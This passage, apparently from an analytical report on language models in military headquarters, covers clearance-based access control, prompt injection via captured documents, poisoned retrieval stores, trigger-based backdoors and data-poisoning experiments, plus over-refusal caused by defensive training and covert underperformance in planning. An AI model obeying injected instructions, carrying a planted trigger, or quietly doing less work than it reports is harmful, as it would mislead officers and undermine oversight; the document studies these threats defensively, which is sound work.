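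The Brazilian Air Force's design stores search results and splits documents into overlapping passages. Both features would need changes in a headquarters with mixed clearances. If a shared system stored results under the question alone, a liaison officer who asked the same question at 05:50 as a planning officer had at 05:40 would receive the passages retrieved for the planning officer. The store must also record whose permissions produced each result. If a Secret paragraph comes just before an unclassified one, the overlap can carry its last sentences into the unclassified passage, so each passage needs the strictest label of any text in it.

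An agent needs the same limits, so it should search with the permissions of the person who asked. If it instead searches the supply database through its own account, which can read everything, any user can ask it to fetch records they could not open themselves.

Access control depends on correct labels and up-to-date attributes. If someone marks the load limit Secret by mistake, an engineer with a lower clearance may not find it. If a planner moves to another brigade and nobody updates the account, the planner can still read the former brigade's current plans. A headquarters can allow an emergency override for mislabelled information, provided the system records each use and a security officer reviews it.

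### A secret that no document contains

Access control checks each passage separately, but a language model combines them. Suppose the supply clerk is allowed to read a request for explosives from the engineers, a notice that closes the road to the bridge from 06:00, and an order that moves the field kitchen back from the river. If the clerk asks what to prepare for this morning, the model could reasonably answer that the brigade will probably blow up the bridge soon after 06:00, even though no document the clerk is allowed to read contains that plan.

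MeriTalk reports that Garrett Lee, a sales executive at Broadcom, gave a similar hypothetical at a conference in November 2026. In it, an AI system has access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployments, with proper controls on each. Somebody asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, and the answer is a list of the force's weak points. Broadcom sells security software, and Lee did not describe a real leak. But intelligence analysts have always combined separate facts in this way, and current models can do everything the example requires. The model also makes the process quicker, because a curious clerk would previously have had to read all the documents and notice the connection.

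Reviewing every combination in advance soon becomes impractical as sources are added, because *n* sources form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. US European Command's first three live sources formed 3 pairs, which a security officer could examine in a morning, but the 200 it had later formed 19,900. The clerk's answer needed three documents, and there are more than 1.3 million ways to choose three sources from 200.

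A headquarters can narrow what each job may search, so that the clerk sees the total weight of a delivery but not its contents. It can also have a second program compare each answer with a list of protected facts, such as the planned demolition, and withhold any answer that comes too close to one. That program will miss some paraphrases and block some harmless answers, and its list becomes an attractive target. Stricter limits also make the system less useful, because planners want it to connect reports from different places. Carroll sees the same danger in her own proposal for AI agents that would collect security assessments from across the government, and advises trying them first on unclassified systems of little importance.

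### Secrets in the weights

With retrieval, a filter can withhold a document from one user and supply it to another. Training makes this much harder because it mixes the content of many documents into the same weights without keeping their labels. Suppose developers train a model on old brigade orders, many of which place the reserve ammunition in a certain quarry. Training makes the quarry's name a more likely continuation of "the reserve ammunition is in". The model may then give the location to anyone who asks, even a user whose search found nothing. Developers can train the model to refuse, but the information remains in the weights, and the model may reveal it in response to a different question.

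The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarises a March 2026 report by MIT Technology Review on a plan to let companies train copies of their models on secret data, such as surveillance reports, in approved data centres. Until then, commercial language models on classified networks could read secret documents but did not learn from them. The Pentagon would own the data and would first run trials with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* gives the main objection, from Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, that staff could get information above their clearance if the whole department used one such model.

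AFCEA's *Building a Specialized GPT* argues for this kind of training. Its writer, Brandon Stackpole, manages a programme for classified communications at an Army signal command. He would train a model on unclassified military text and then on classified libraries, using a network with no outside connection. Cleared analysts would correct its answers. To prevent invented answers, the system would have to find documents for every question and cite them. Stackpole concludes that users should trust this system and not the AI itself.

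The isolated network would keep secrets from outsiders, but Mehta's concern is about insiders with different clearances. The citation rule does not solve that problem either. Even if a model is told to use only the documents it has retrieved, its answer still comes from weights that contain whatever it learned in training. If the documents supply all the facts, there is less reason to train on secret ones. The model might learn enough military language from unclassified text, and retrieval could supply the secrets to those allowed to see them.

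Reports easily confuse the two methods, as they do with the Army's VictorBot, a chatbot attached to a forum where soldiers share advice. VictorBot cites the posts it used. IBTimes UK's *US Army Builds First AI Chatbot for Troops*, citing a WIRED interview with the Army's chief technology officer, says that the Army trained it on classified data from Ukraine and Iran. Semafor's *The US Army is developing its own chatbot* (2026), drawing on the same WIRED report, says only "internal information". The U.S. Army's *US Army Combined Arms Command advances AI-powered knowledge platform, VICTOR* (2026) describes a mobile app that brings together doctrine and lessons from units, and does not mention classified training data. The first users received the app in August, and the Army planned to release it to the whole force in the autumn.

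The claim about classified training is therefore unconfirmed. "Trained on" may loosely describe a model that searches more than 500 collections of documents, in which case ordinary filters could still work. If the Army did train the model on classified documents, it would be unsuitable for an app meant for soldiers of every rank. Its weights would also need as much protection as the most highly classified document used in training, even on a laptop near the front.

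The safest rule is to let people use a model only if they may see everything in its training data. A force could train one model for each classification level, but need-to-know restrictions make this unmanageable. With ten operations, each open to a different group, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations of access, too many to train a model for each. Removing a secret later is also difficult because, while an administrator can delete a document from a store in seconds, the reliable way to remove it from a model's weights is to train again without it.

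### How to classify an answer

When a person summarises secret documents, American classification rules require the summary to carry the markings of its sources. A planning assistant can do the same automatically by giving each answer the highest classification level in the prompt and limiting it to countries allowed to see every passage. If one passage is open to countries A and B and another to B and C, only B may receive the answer. If the model was trained on secret data, its answers can never be classified lower than that data.

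This rule often marks answers too high. Suppose the planning officer asks whether the bridge can carry a 60-tonne tank, and the search also returns the tank company's position. The answer "yes" becomes Secret and the ally cannot see it, although the load limit is unclassified. Earlier turns of the conversation are also part of the prompt, so one Secret passage at 05:40 raises the level of every later answer until the officer starts a new conversation.

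Giving an answer the highest label in its prompt can also mark it too low. The supply clerk's three documents might all be unclassified, but the conclusion drawn from them, that the brigade is about to blow up the bridge, is plainly secret. The highest label in the prompt is therefore only a minimum, and someone who understands the operation has to decide whether the answer needs a higher one.

When the ally needs an answer quickly, generating a new one is safer than editing the old one. The officer opens an empty conversation and has the system search only passages the ally may read. The new answer then contains no restricted text, provided the officer puts none in the question. A person must still check what the ally could infer from it, but no longer has to search three pages for Secret details.

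### What the log must hold

Suppose the commander orders the engineers to blow up the bridge at 05:58, and it turns out that civilians were on it. Investigators, including any who must settle legal responsibility, will want to know what the staff asked, what the model answered and what people changed. A list of logins would not be enough. The log needs these records:

| Record | What investigators can establish |
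|---|---|
| User, terminal, time and the user's attributes at that moment | Who asked, and what they were allowed to see |
| The complete prompt, with standing instructions, feedback rules and earlier turns | What text the model received |
| The exact version of each retrieved passage, and a list of those the system dropped | Whether a warning about civilians was missing, out of date or filtered out |
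| Model version, a fingerprint of its weights, and settings | Whether an update changed the advice |
| The full answer and every tool call | What the model recommended and what the software did |
| Each edit, with the editor's name | Which words came from the model and which from the staff |
| The approval, the signed order and the time between answer and approval | Who decided, and how long they had |

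The log must contain the answer itself because running the model again may produce a different one. The model picks words partly at random, and the documents will have changed by then. If the model also generated an explanation of its choice, the log should include it because the commander read it, but the explanation does not prove how the software arrived at the plan.

Logs also help to catch misuse while it is happening. If a clerk asks about the positions of twelve units in one night, a security officer should ask why, though the clerk may have a good reason. This only works if the log names the right person, so on a tablet that stays logged in all day, the system could require a card or a short code before it shows sensitive plans or accepts an approval.

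An intruder, or an officer who wants to hide a mistake, may try to alter the record afterwards. To expose this, the software can compute a fingerprint of each entry together with the previous entry's fingerprint, *h*ₙ = *H*(entryₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁). Changing an early entry then changes every later fingerprint. The brigade sends the latest fingerprint to division every few minutes, so that nobody can rebuild the chain without detection. A 32-byte fingerprint takes about 0.03 seconds to send on a 9.6 kbit/s radio. The text of one prompt with five full passages is roughly 20 kilobytes and would take 17 seconds, so the full log has to stay in the command post until a faster link is available.

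That log is among the most sensitive files in the headquarters because it gathers the staff's questions, the secret passages and the rejected plans in one place. It needs encryption and its own access limits, and system administrators should not be able to edit it. If the crew abandons the vehicle and erases the disk key, the log is lost too. It cannot be rebuilt from the fingerprints at division, which can only reveal forgery, so the brigade should regularly copy the encrypted log by cable to a second vehicle and keep a copy of its key elsewhere.

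## Manipulated inputs, poisoned models and untrusted suppliers

The log of the bridge decision would contain every word the model received, but it would not show whether those words were true. The message tags in the Portuguese NC2S system protect integrity only by revealing changes made in transit. They cannot correct a report that was wrong when the crew sent it, and they do not help with text that the enemy wrote and the brigade chose to read.

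Intelligence officers in a command post read a lot of enemy text. They translate captured papers, transcribe intercepted radio calls and follow social media, and a language model can speed up all of this. An ordinary office can tell its staff to keep strangers' documents out of the chatbot, but intelligence officers cannot follow that rule because reading such documents is their job.

### Four ways to spoil the plans

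Suppose the enemy wants the brigade to put its tank company at the bridge, because the real crossing will be at a ford ten kilometres upstream.

The enemy could drive thirty old trucks with sheet-metal turrets towards the bridge as decoys. The model would then plan for an attack by tanks, even though every part of the system had worked. Armies deceived each other like this long before computers, and the remedy is still to look again, perhaps with radar or a lower-flying drone.

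Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. Suppose a patrol finds papers in a wrecked enemy vehicle, and an intelligence officer scans them for translation. One page has a sentence between two fuel tables that tells the software to leave a particular ford out of every plan. A human translator would find this odd and report it, but a model may obey. Researchers call this indirect injection because someone other than the user wrote the hostile text, whereas in direct injection the user types it.

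An intruder could also poison the retrieval store by adding a note that the ford is too deep for vehicles until May. The note contains no instruction, and the model uses it as a fact. Even in a store of 100,000 passages, the note makes up a fifth of what the model reads for this question if the search selects it as one of five passages. The intruder could get in with a stolen account or through a flaw in one of the platform's many applications.

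A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Months before the battle, someone with access to the training data might have taught the model to overlook river crossings whenever a report mentions a particular vehicle marking. The enemy paints that marking on its leading truck, and the drone crew reports it. An air gap prevents the model from sending the plans to anyone outside, but it does not prevent this attack, because the brigade itself enters the report containing the trigger into the isolated network.

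In all four cases the officer sees much the same thing, three well-written plans that do not mention the ford. The repairs are quite different:

| Case | What is false or hostile | How long it lasts | How to end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy | The scene in front of the drone | Until someone looks more closely | Check with another sensor |
| Prompt injection | Text in one document | As long as the text stays in the conversation or the store | Remove the document and start a new conversation |
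| Poisoned store | A fact in a stored passage | Every time the search selects the passage | Restore an earlier version |
| Backdoor | The weights | As long as the headquarters uses the model | Replace the model |

### Why models confuse data with instructions

In ordinary software, engineers can keep commands and data apart. A program that searches a personnel list treats whatever the user types as a name, even if it looks like a command. A language model has no such separation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* that an agent reads everything as a single sequence of text, whatever its source. Developers put markers between the parts, but the model processes the markers as text too. It computes each new word from the whole sequence, giving some parts more weight than others, and a hostile passage can reduce the weight given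 to the standing instructions.

Text from the developer and the user is usually treated as trusted, and output from tools such as web search as untrusted. Retrieved documents fall in between. Wang and colleagues found that most researchers treat them as trusted, which would be a mistake if the document store includes captured documents.

In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a review dated September 2026, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues still call this failure to separate instructions from untrusted text a basic weakness of current models. They add that an agent's memory can carry the hostile text into later sessions. Even within one session, the prompt includes earlier turns. If an officer had the captured page translated at 05:40 and asked for plans in the same conversation at 05:50, the prompt would still contain the page.

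Syed and colleagues report that Zhan and colleagues, in an older benchmark, tested 30 tool-using agents with 1,054 cases of indirect injection. An agent built on GPT-4 followed the hostile instruction in about one case in four, and more often when the attacker reinforced the instruction. GPT-4 is now old, so the figure does not describe present-day models. But even a low success rate is a problem for defenders, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds one time in four, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%. If each attempt succeeds one time in fifty, the probability is still about 18%.

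Published success rates may also overstate how well the defences work. Wang and colleagues collected 37 papers on attacks, published up to October 2025. In 14 of them, software searched automatically for text that would work, but developers still test their defences mainly against attacks that people wrote by hand. In 27, the attackers hid the hostile text from people, for example inside an image or a long document, so an officer skimming the captured page might miss it.

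All these tests used civilian tasks or general-purpose models. No public report appears to describe a successful prompt injection against a working command post, although an army that suffered one would have good reason to keep it secret.

### Defences and what they cost

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions that arrive inside data. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) measured how this training affects a model's ordinary work. They tested small models with and without two kinds of defensive training, StruQ and SecAlign, on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle office work, banking, travel and messages. The tasks contained no real attacks, though a tool's reply sometimes included a phrase that resembled one.

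| Model | Defensive training | Valid first step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta's own version of SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

Many of the trained models failed at the first step, before they had read any outside text. StruQ mostly made them produce commands that the software could not parse, while SecAlign made them refuse to use their tools. Llama-3-8B with StruQ usually recovered by trying again. Mistral-7B with SecAlign almost never did, and ran out of steps on 99% of the tasks. Without any defence, Mistral ran out of steps on about half the tasks. The 13% that the paper's abstract compares with this 99% is the figure for undefended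 Llama.

The trained models also refused harmless requests. Llama-3-8B with StruQ refused 70.5% of a set of technical texts that contained expressions such as "override timeout settings". Li and Zhao conclude that the training taught the models to react to suspicious words instead of recognising attacks. This would be a serious handicap in a headquarters, where orders routinely include words such as "attack" and "bypass".

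They also report that defensive training made Llama-3-8B worse at stopping attacks. It refused 82.7% of 289 attack samples without the training, 37.4% with StruQ and 26.7% with SecAlign. This comparison is weaker than it looks because a sample counted as stopped only if the model refused. A model that ignored a hostile sentence and did the task would have counted as a failure. Some samples were also harmful requests from the user, which these defences were not designed to stop.

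The task completion rate of Meta's own version was only one percentage point lower than that of the undefended Llama, although the two used slightly different base models. Defensive training done well can therefore leave a model's abilities almost intact. All these models are small and far behind current ones, but a brigade without a link to the rear might have to use a small model. The brigade should test the defended version on its own planning tasks before relying on it.

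A more reliable approach is to use software outside the model to separate control from data. The software fixes the list of steps before anyone opens the captured page. A separate model with no access to tools or plans then reads the page and may return only a vehicle type from a list, a number, a place and a time. Ordinary code rejects anything else. This blocks a sentence about the ford but not a false number.

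Strict separation makes the system less flexible. Suppose the officer writes, "Check the engineers' file, and if they have already placed charges on the bridge, fetch the firing plan." The next step depends on the file's contents. Strict separation blocks this request, while a looser version lets a forged file trigger the step. Wang and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks failed to show this loss of flexibility because they mostly used tasks that the user had fully specified. On such tasks, a defence can score well by ignoring what the agent reads.

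Limiting a model's tools reduces the damage when another defence fails. A planning assistant that can search and draft but not send orders cannot move the tank company on its own, though it may still mislead the officer. The model that translates captured papers should have even fewer permissions, because an injected instruction can leak only what the model can read. The drawback is that an officer has to transfer results between the two systems by hand.

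Provenance checks establish where a text came from. A signature can confirm that the engineers wrote the note about the ford, and the store can require a second person to approve any change to a load limit or a crossing. Captured papers can carry a permanent label marking them as enemy material. Every summary of them needs the same label, since it may repeat the hostile instruction or the false fact. Waiting for a second approval is reasonable for an engineers' file that changes once a month, but a drone report loses a third of its value if it waits ten minutes for a signature. And if the enemy has captured the drone crew's equipment, the signature on a false report will be valid.

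The last defence is to have a person confirm each action. If an agent makes 40 tool calls to prepare three plans and the officer spends 15 seconds on each call, confirmation takes ten of the thirty minutes available. Syed and colleagues list approval fatigue among the risks, and by the thirtieth request the officer is probably clicking without reading. It is better to ask for confirmation only before actions that send something outside the headquarters or that nobody can undo, and to show exactly what will go to whom. Confirmation would not have exposed the ford's omission from the plans, because nothing on the screen showed the officer that it was missing.

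When Wang and colleagues tested eight defences, none combined strong protection, useful results and speed. Filters that examine the text were quick, but careful wording could get past them. Defences that monitor the agent's actions set firmer limits but used up to three times as much computing, or stopped the agent too early to finish complex tasks. If three plans normally take a minute, tripling that time is acceptable at the bridge. On the Brazilian laptop, it would extend the wait for such plans from 20 to 40 minutes to one to two hours.

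### How little poisoned data it takes

A false note picked up by retrieval can affect a single answer, but poisoned training data can affect every answer the model gives. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Souly and colleagues in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The number needed did not grow with the amount of clean data, so larger data sets did not make the models safer. A person could write 250 documents in a few weeks or generate them with a language model in minutes.

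Other experiments suggest that clean data can dilute poisoned data. In one mentioned by Clarke and colleagues, attackers who controlled less than about 5% of the examples of good and bad answers used in training failed to plant a backdoor that worked on every request. The amount of poisoned data needed therefore depends on the kind of training and the behaviour the attacker wants, and 250 is not a general threshold.

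In their own experiments, from November 2026, Clarke and colleagues found a case in which adding ordinary data made poisoning more effective. They tested a harmless behaviour, answering in German, triggered by the name Michael. The poisoned examples were 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German words, that a German-speaking version of the model had written for a user called Michael. A model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users were mixed in, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

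They suggest that the model cannot tell from the poisoned lists alone whether German goes with number lists or with Michael. The clean lists have the same format without Michael and without the German influence, so they point to the name. A simple regression model expresses the idea:

L = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀))

L is the share of the planted behaviour that the trigger brings out, *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples and *n*꜀ is the number of clean ones. The similarity *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data of exactly the same kind. The constants *a* and *c* describe how strongly the model resists a change in its response to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the formula gives 3% for the 5,000 poisoned lists on their own and 76% with the clean ones, compared with measured rates of 0% and 72%.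 The agreement is encouraging but does not prove the explanation, because the researchers chose the constants to illustrate the effect.

The effect was weaker for a harmful behaviour. In a test with examples of cheating on tasks, mixing in clean data raised the share of misaligned answers under the trigger from 6.7% to 15.7%, while the share under a normal prompt stayed at about 4%. Clean data on unrelated subjects strengthened the poisoning much less, and in the German experiment not at all. Apart from a small image classifier, the experiments covered further training of two small, already trained language models. Nobody knows yet whether the same thing happens when a developer trains a large model from the start.

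The finding matters for armed forces that adapt commercial models to their own documents. Suppose a contractor supplies several thousand sample reports, all from one brand of sensor. A security team trains a test model on these reports alone, finds nothing wrong and approves them. The army then mixes them with its own reports from other sensors, and the brand name becomes a trigger. The team would be more likely to notice the trigger if it tested the finished model with prompts containing each source's distinctive names and formats. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing the data, but have not tested whether this works.

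### Chinese military models built on Llama and DeepSeek

Armed forces usually adapt a large model that a company has already trained instead of training their own, so they inherit whatever that company put into the weights. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes ChatBIT, which researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) built from Meta's Llama-13B for military conversation and intelligence work with public sources. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce this once the weights were public.

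ChatBIT scored higher than Vicuna-13B, another model based on Llama, on BLEU and ROUGE. These measures mainly count how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, so they are a poor test of whether military advice is sound. In one published example, ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not. The developers considered the model ready to answer military questions and support operations. Their research papers show that they built and tested it, but not that a headquarters uses it.

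According to Cheung, the Chinese researchers complained that Llama had learned from general-purpose text and too little Chinese. One remedy was to train models on collections that included classified documents, which leave traces in the weights. Another was LoRA, a method that needs little computing power because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A backdoor in the original weights could therefore survive the adaptation. Nothing suggests that Meta planted one, but the PLA would have had little means of ruling it out.

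Using DeepSeek's models means the PLA does not have to rely on a foreign developer. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) identified dozens of PLA procurement documents over six months that requested tools based on these models. That is a tiny share of the notices on the procurement platform, which posts around 25,000 a day, or about 4.5 million in six months. But PLA researchers also recommend DeepSeek in their publications, partly because it can run on Huawei's chips and reduces dependence on Western suppliers. One of the largest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company that sells computers with those chips.

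A model from a domestic supplier may still have been tampered with. Cheung and Lau report that some Chinese analysts worry about manipulation and data leaks because parts of the software around DeepSeek are open to everyone. Supporters of wide deployment propose three layers of protection: federated verification, watermark tracing and multifactor authentication. Watermarks can help trace a stolen copy, and multifactor authentication makes a stolen password less useful, but neither would reveal a trigger that was in the weights from the start.

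### Chinese models in American companies

By contrast, some American companies use Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on these models, after spending seven months examining how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor, use them. The companies chose the models for their performance, flexibility and price. According to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token when companies pay for access over the internet.

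The committees' chairmen compare the models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American phone companies kept buying after Congress warned against it in 2012. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace the equipment. The chairmen argue that a model is harder to trace than a radio mast because a company can adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports, for instance, that Cursor's coding model Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. A supplier of command-post software could use such a tool to write its code without ever delivering a Chinese model to the army.

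The report is less specific about what might be wrong with the models. One of its five findings is that their behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Uren calls this part "a bit handwavy" and points out that any AI system may have hidden faults. That is fair, and an American model can also be poisoned, since developers collect much of their training text from websites where anyone can publish. But a hostile state would gain far more from a hidden fault in a brigade's planning assistant than in a food delivery app. An army therefore has good reason to be stricter than DoorDash about a supplier's nationality, even without evidence of a backdoor.

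The chairmen's most concrete example concerns a different danger, an attacker using a model against others rather than a model harming the organisation that installed it. In late September and early October, someone broke into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI in September, also concerns a different problem. It accuses Chinese developers of copying Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok by training their own models on vast numbers of those models' answers. Such copying means that a model's nationality is an incomplete guide to where its behaviour came from.

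*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's 12 recommendations. The government should evaluate Chinese models systematically, keep them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and create an AI bill of materials, which lists the models and other AI components in a product. For a command post, this list would need to cover the tools programmers used as well as the software they delivered. An order made public in October already bans DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies. Mint reports that Cursor plans to explore phasing out Chinese models.

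### What an inspection of the weights can establish

DoorDash told the committees that it checks model files with cryptographic hashes and accepts only secure file formats, according to Uren. If a file's hash matches the one the developer published, nobody has altered the file since then. A secure format prevents the file from running hidden code when a computer opens it. Both checks take little effort, and a brigade should repeat them after every update, but a model poisoned before its developer published it would pass both.

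If a supplier has adapted a known model, engineers can also subtract the original weights from the new ones to see where they differ. The result is millions or billions of unlabeled numbers. Researchers can look for unusual patterns in them and sometimes find what a group of numbers does, but failing to find a backdoor does not prove there is none.

Testing has a similar limit, because there are too many possible triggers to try. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word triggers, and a computer testing 1,000 a second would need 29 days to try them all. Three-word triggers would take about 4,000 years. A trigger could also be a date or a style of writing. But testers do not always need the exact trigger. In the cheating experiment, Clarke and colleagues tried a prompt that only resembled the real one. It produced misaligned answers 9.5% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the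 model before training. A thorough tester might notice such a rise and investigate. DoorDash also treats the model's output as untrusted, which is sensible because no inspection can clear a model completely.

A headquarters can apply the same rule by giving the bridge request to two models from unrelated developers and comparing the plans. The models are unlikely to share a backdoor, so if only one plan includes the ford, the officer has a reason to ask why. The comparison will not help if both models receive the same false note about the water depth.

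## Whether the advice is accurate and consistent

Two models can return different plans for the bridge even when nobody has tampered with either, because language models make mistakes. There are several kinds of mistakes, and a remedy for one kind may not fix the others.

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, such as a load limit of 70 tonnes when the engineers' file gives 50. Checking the file exposes the error. A plan can also be unworkable without containing a false statement. For example, a demolition plan will fail if the engineers need 40 minutes to reach the bridge and the column needs 30, even if every figure in the plan is correct. Finding this fault requires a calculation or a simulation.

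Inconsistency means the same question gets different answers. The system might advise one officer to block a bridge and another to blow it up, and neither will notice unless they compare answers. Covert underperformance means a model does a job badly without reporting it. If an officer asks it to compare three routes for the tank company, it might examine one and write as if it had examined all three. To catch this, somebody has to compare the work done with the work requested.

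### False statements

A model hallucinates when it adds something that no source contains. Repeating a poisoned note about the ford is a different failure, because the model reports its source correctly. Caballero and Jenkins (2024), in *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications*, warn that hallucination could be catastrophic in a war even if the model only writes summaries, because senior commanders may base decisions on them. Summarising is riskier than it looks because people read a summary to avoid reading the originals.

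Developers do not always publish enough for a military buyer to judge how often a model hallucinates. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who examined the system card, or accompanying technical document, for GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's most capable models. They found that it barely described OpenAI's internal hallucination test and omitted even the number of questions. That number matters because a small test, such as the Brazilian pilot's ten questions, leaves the true error rate very uncertain. Even a large civilian test would reveal little about how the model handles a brigade's abbreviations and map references.

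### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared AI planning tools with human staffs in a series of experiments in Las Vegas called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software teams spend about two weeks building tools with advice from the people who will use them. Crews then work through simulated combat with and without the tools. Officials reported these results for 2025:

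| Experiment | Task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | Various battle management decisions | Seven times faster with AI | Machine errors on a par with human errors |
| DASH-2 | Matching weapons to targets | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes | Accuracy on a par with humans, or plans that were not all viable, depending on the official |
| DASH-3 | Complete courses of action (COAs) | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for humans |

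The DASH-1 crew first fought a scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. Practice may therefore explain some of the improvement.

Officials gave quite different impressions of the software's accuracy in DASH-2. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude as saying that the machine's plans "weren’t necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle. Claude told The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software might, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. The official release, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, says the software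 was about as accurate as humans. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that one company's recommendations were about 70% valid and that a single fix would have raised this above 90%.

These accounts can all be true if the human staff also produced many faulty plans, but none of them gives the human error rate. An equal error rate is also less reassuring when the machine produces far more plans. Two companies' tools each generated over 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. If 70% of 300 solutions are valid, 90 are faulty. An officer who spent ten seconds on each of the 300 would need 50 minutes. The tools ranked their solutions, but this helps only if the faulty ones end up near the bottom.

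In DASH-3, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain were given tasks that included planning air strikes, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human plans.

Ohlund himself listed reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Most participants had trained for air operations, and the organisers deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems that also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. They had about 20 pages to absorb and an hour to solve the problems, and they often forgot details. The company behind the best tool had cleaned all the data in advance. This makes the comparison uneven. A staff in a real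 crisis may also be tired and facing something new, so the test was realistic in that respect, but a brigade's data will not be as clean as the company's.

The 97% also does not show that developers had fixed the fault that Claude described. The simulation did not fully include weather, so the organisers announced effects such as closed airfields themselves. The 48% refers to options rather than decisions. If each of three human plans has a 48% chance of being viable, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is viable is 1 − 0.52^3, or about 86%, and an experienced commander may well pick a viable one. The Air Force's account of DASH-3 does not give the number of plans or mention blind grading, which the CADET test used.

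Ohlund said the team observed no hallucinations, but the Air Force has not identified which tools used language models. DASH-3 is therefore evidence that software can outperform an overstretched staff at drafting plans, but only weak evidence about language models. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. The Air Force has continued the series, but its September 2026 release, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, does not include the share of plans that were viable.

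### Different answers to the same question

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so two officers who type the same request can get different plans. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how random the choice is. If the model gives word *i* a score *z*ᵢ, the probability of picking that word is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*). As *T* approaches 0, the probability of picking the word with the highest score approaches 1.

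Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, measured how much such advice varies. They described a fictitious crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait to five models and asked each for a free-form recommendation to the American president. Earlier studies had models choose from a list, which makes answers easy to compare but leaves out most of what a real adviser would write.

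To compare free text, the researchers needed a measure that responds to meaning more than to wording. They based theirs on an existing method called BERTScore:

1. Software turns each token in both answers into an embedding that also reflects the words around it.
2. For each token in the first answer, it finds the most similar token in the second by cosine similarity. The average of these similarities is the recall, *R*.
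3. It does the same starting from the second answer, which gives the precision, *P*.
4. It combines them as *F* = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) and rescales the result to run from about 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones.
5. The inconsistency score is 1 − *F*.

The researchers made 20 runs per model. In each run, they collected 20 answers at *T* = 1 and averaged the score over all 190 pairs of answers. To interpret the scores, they also compared ordinary texts with altered versions. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping most of the wording gave 0.37. They took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differ in meaning.

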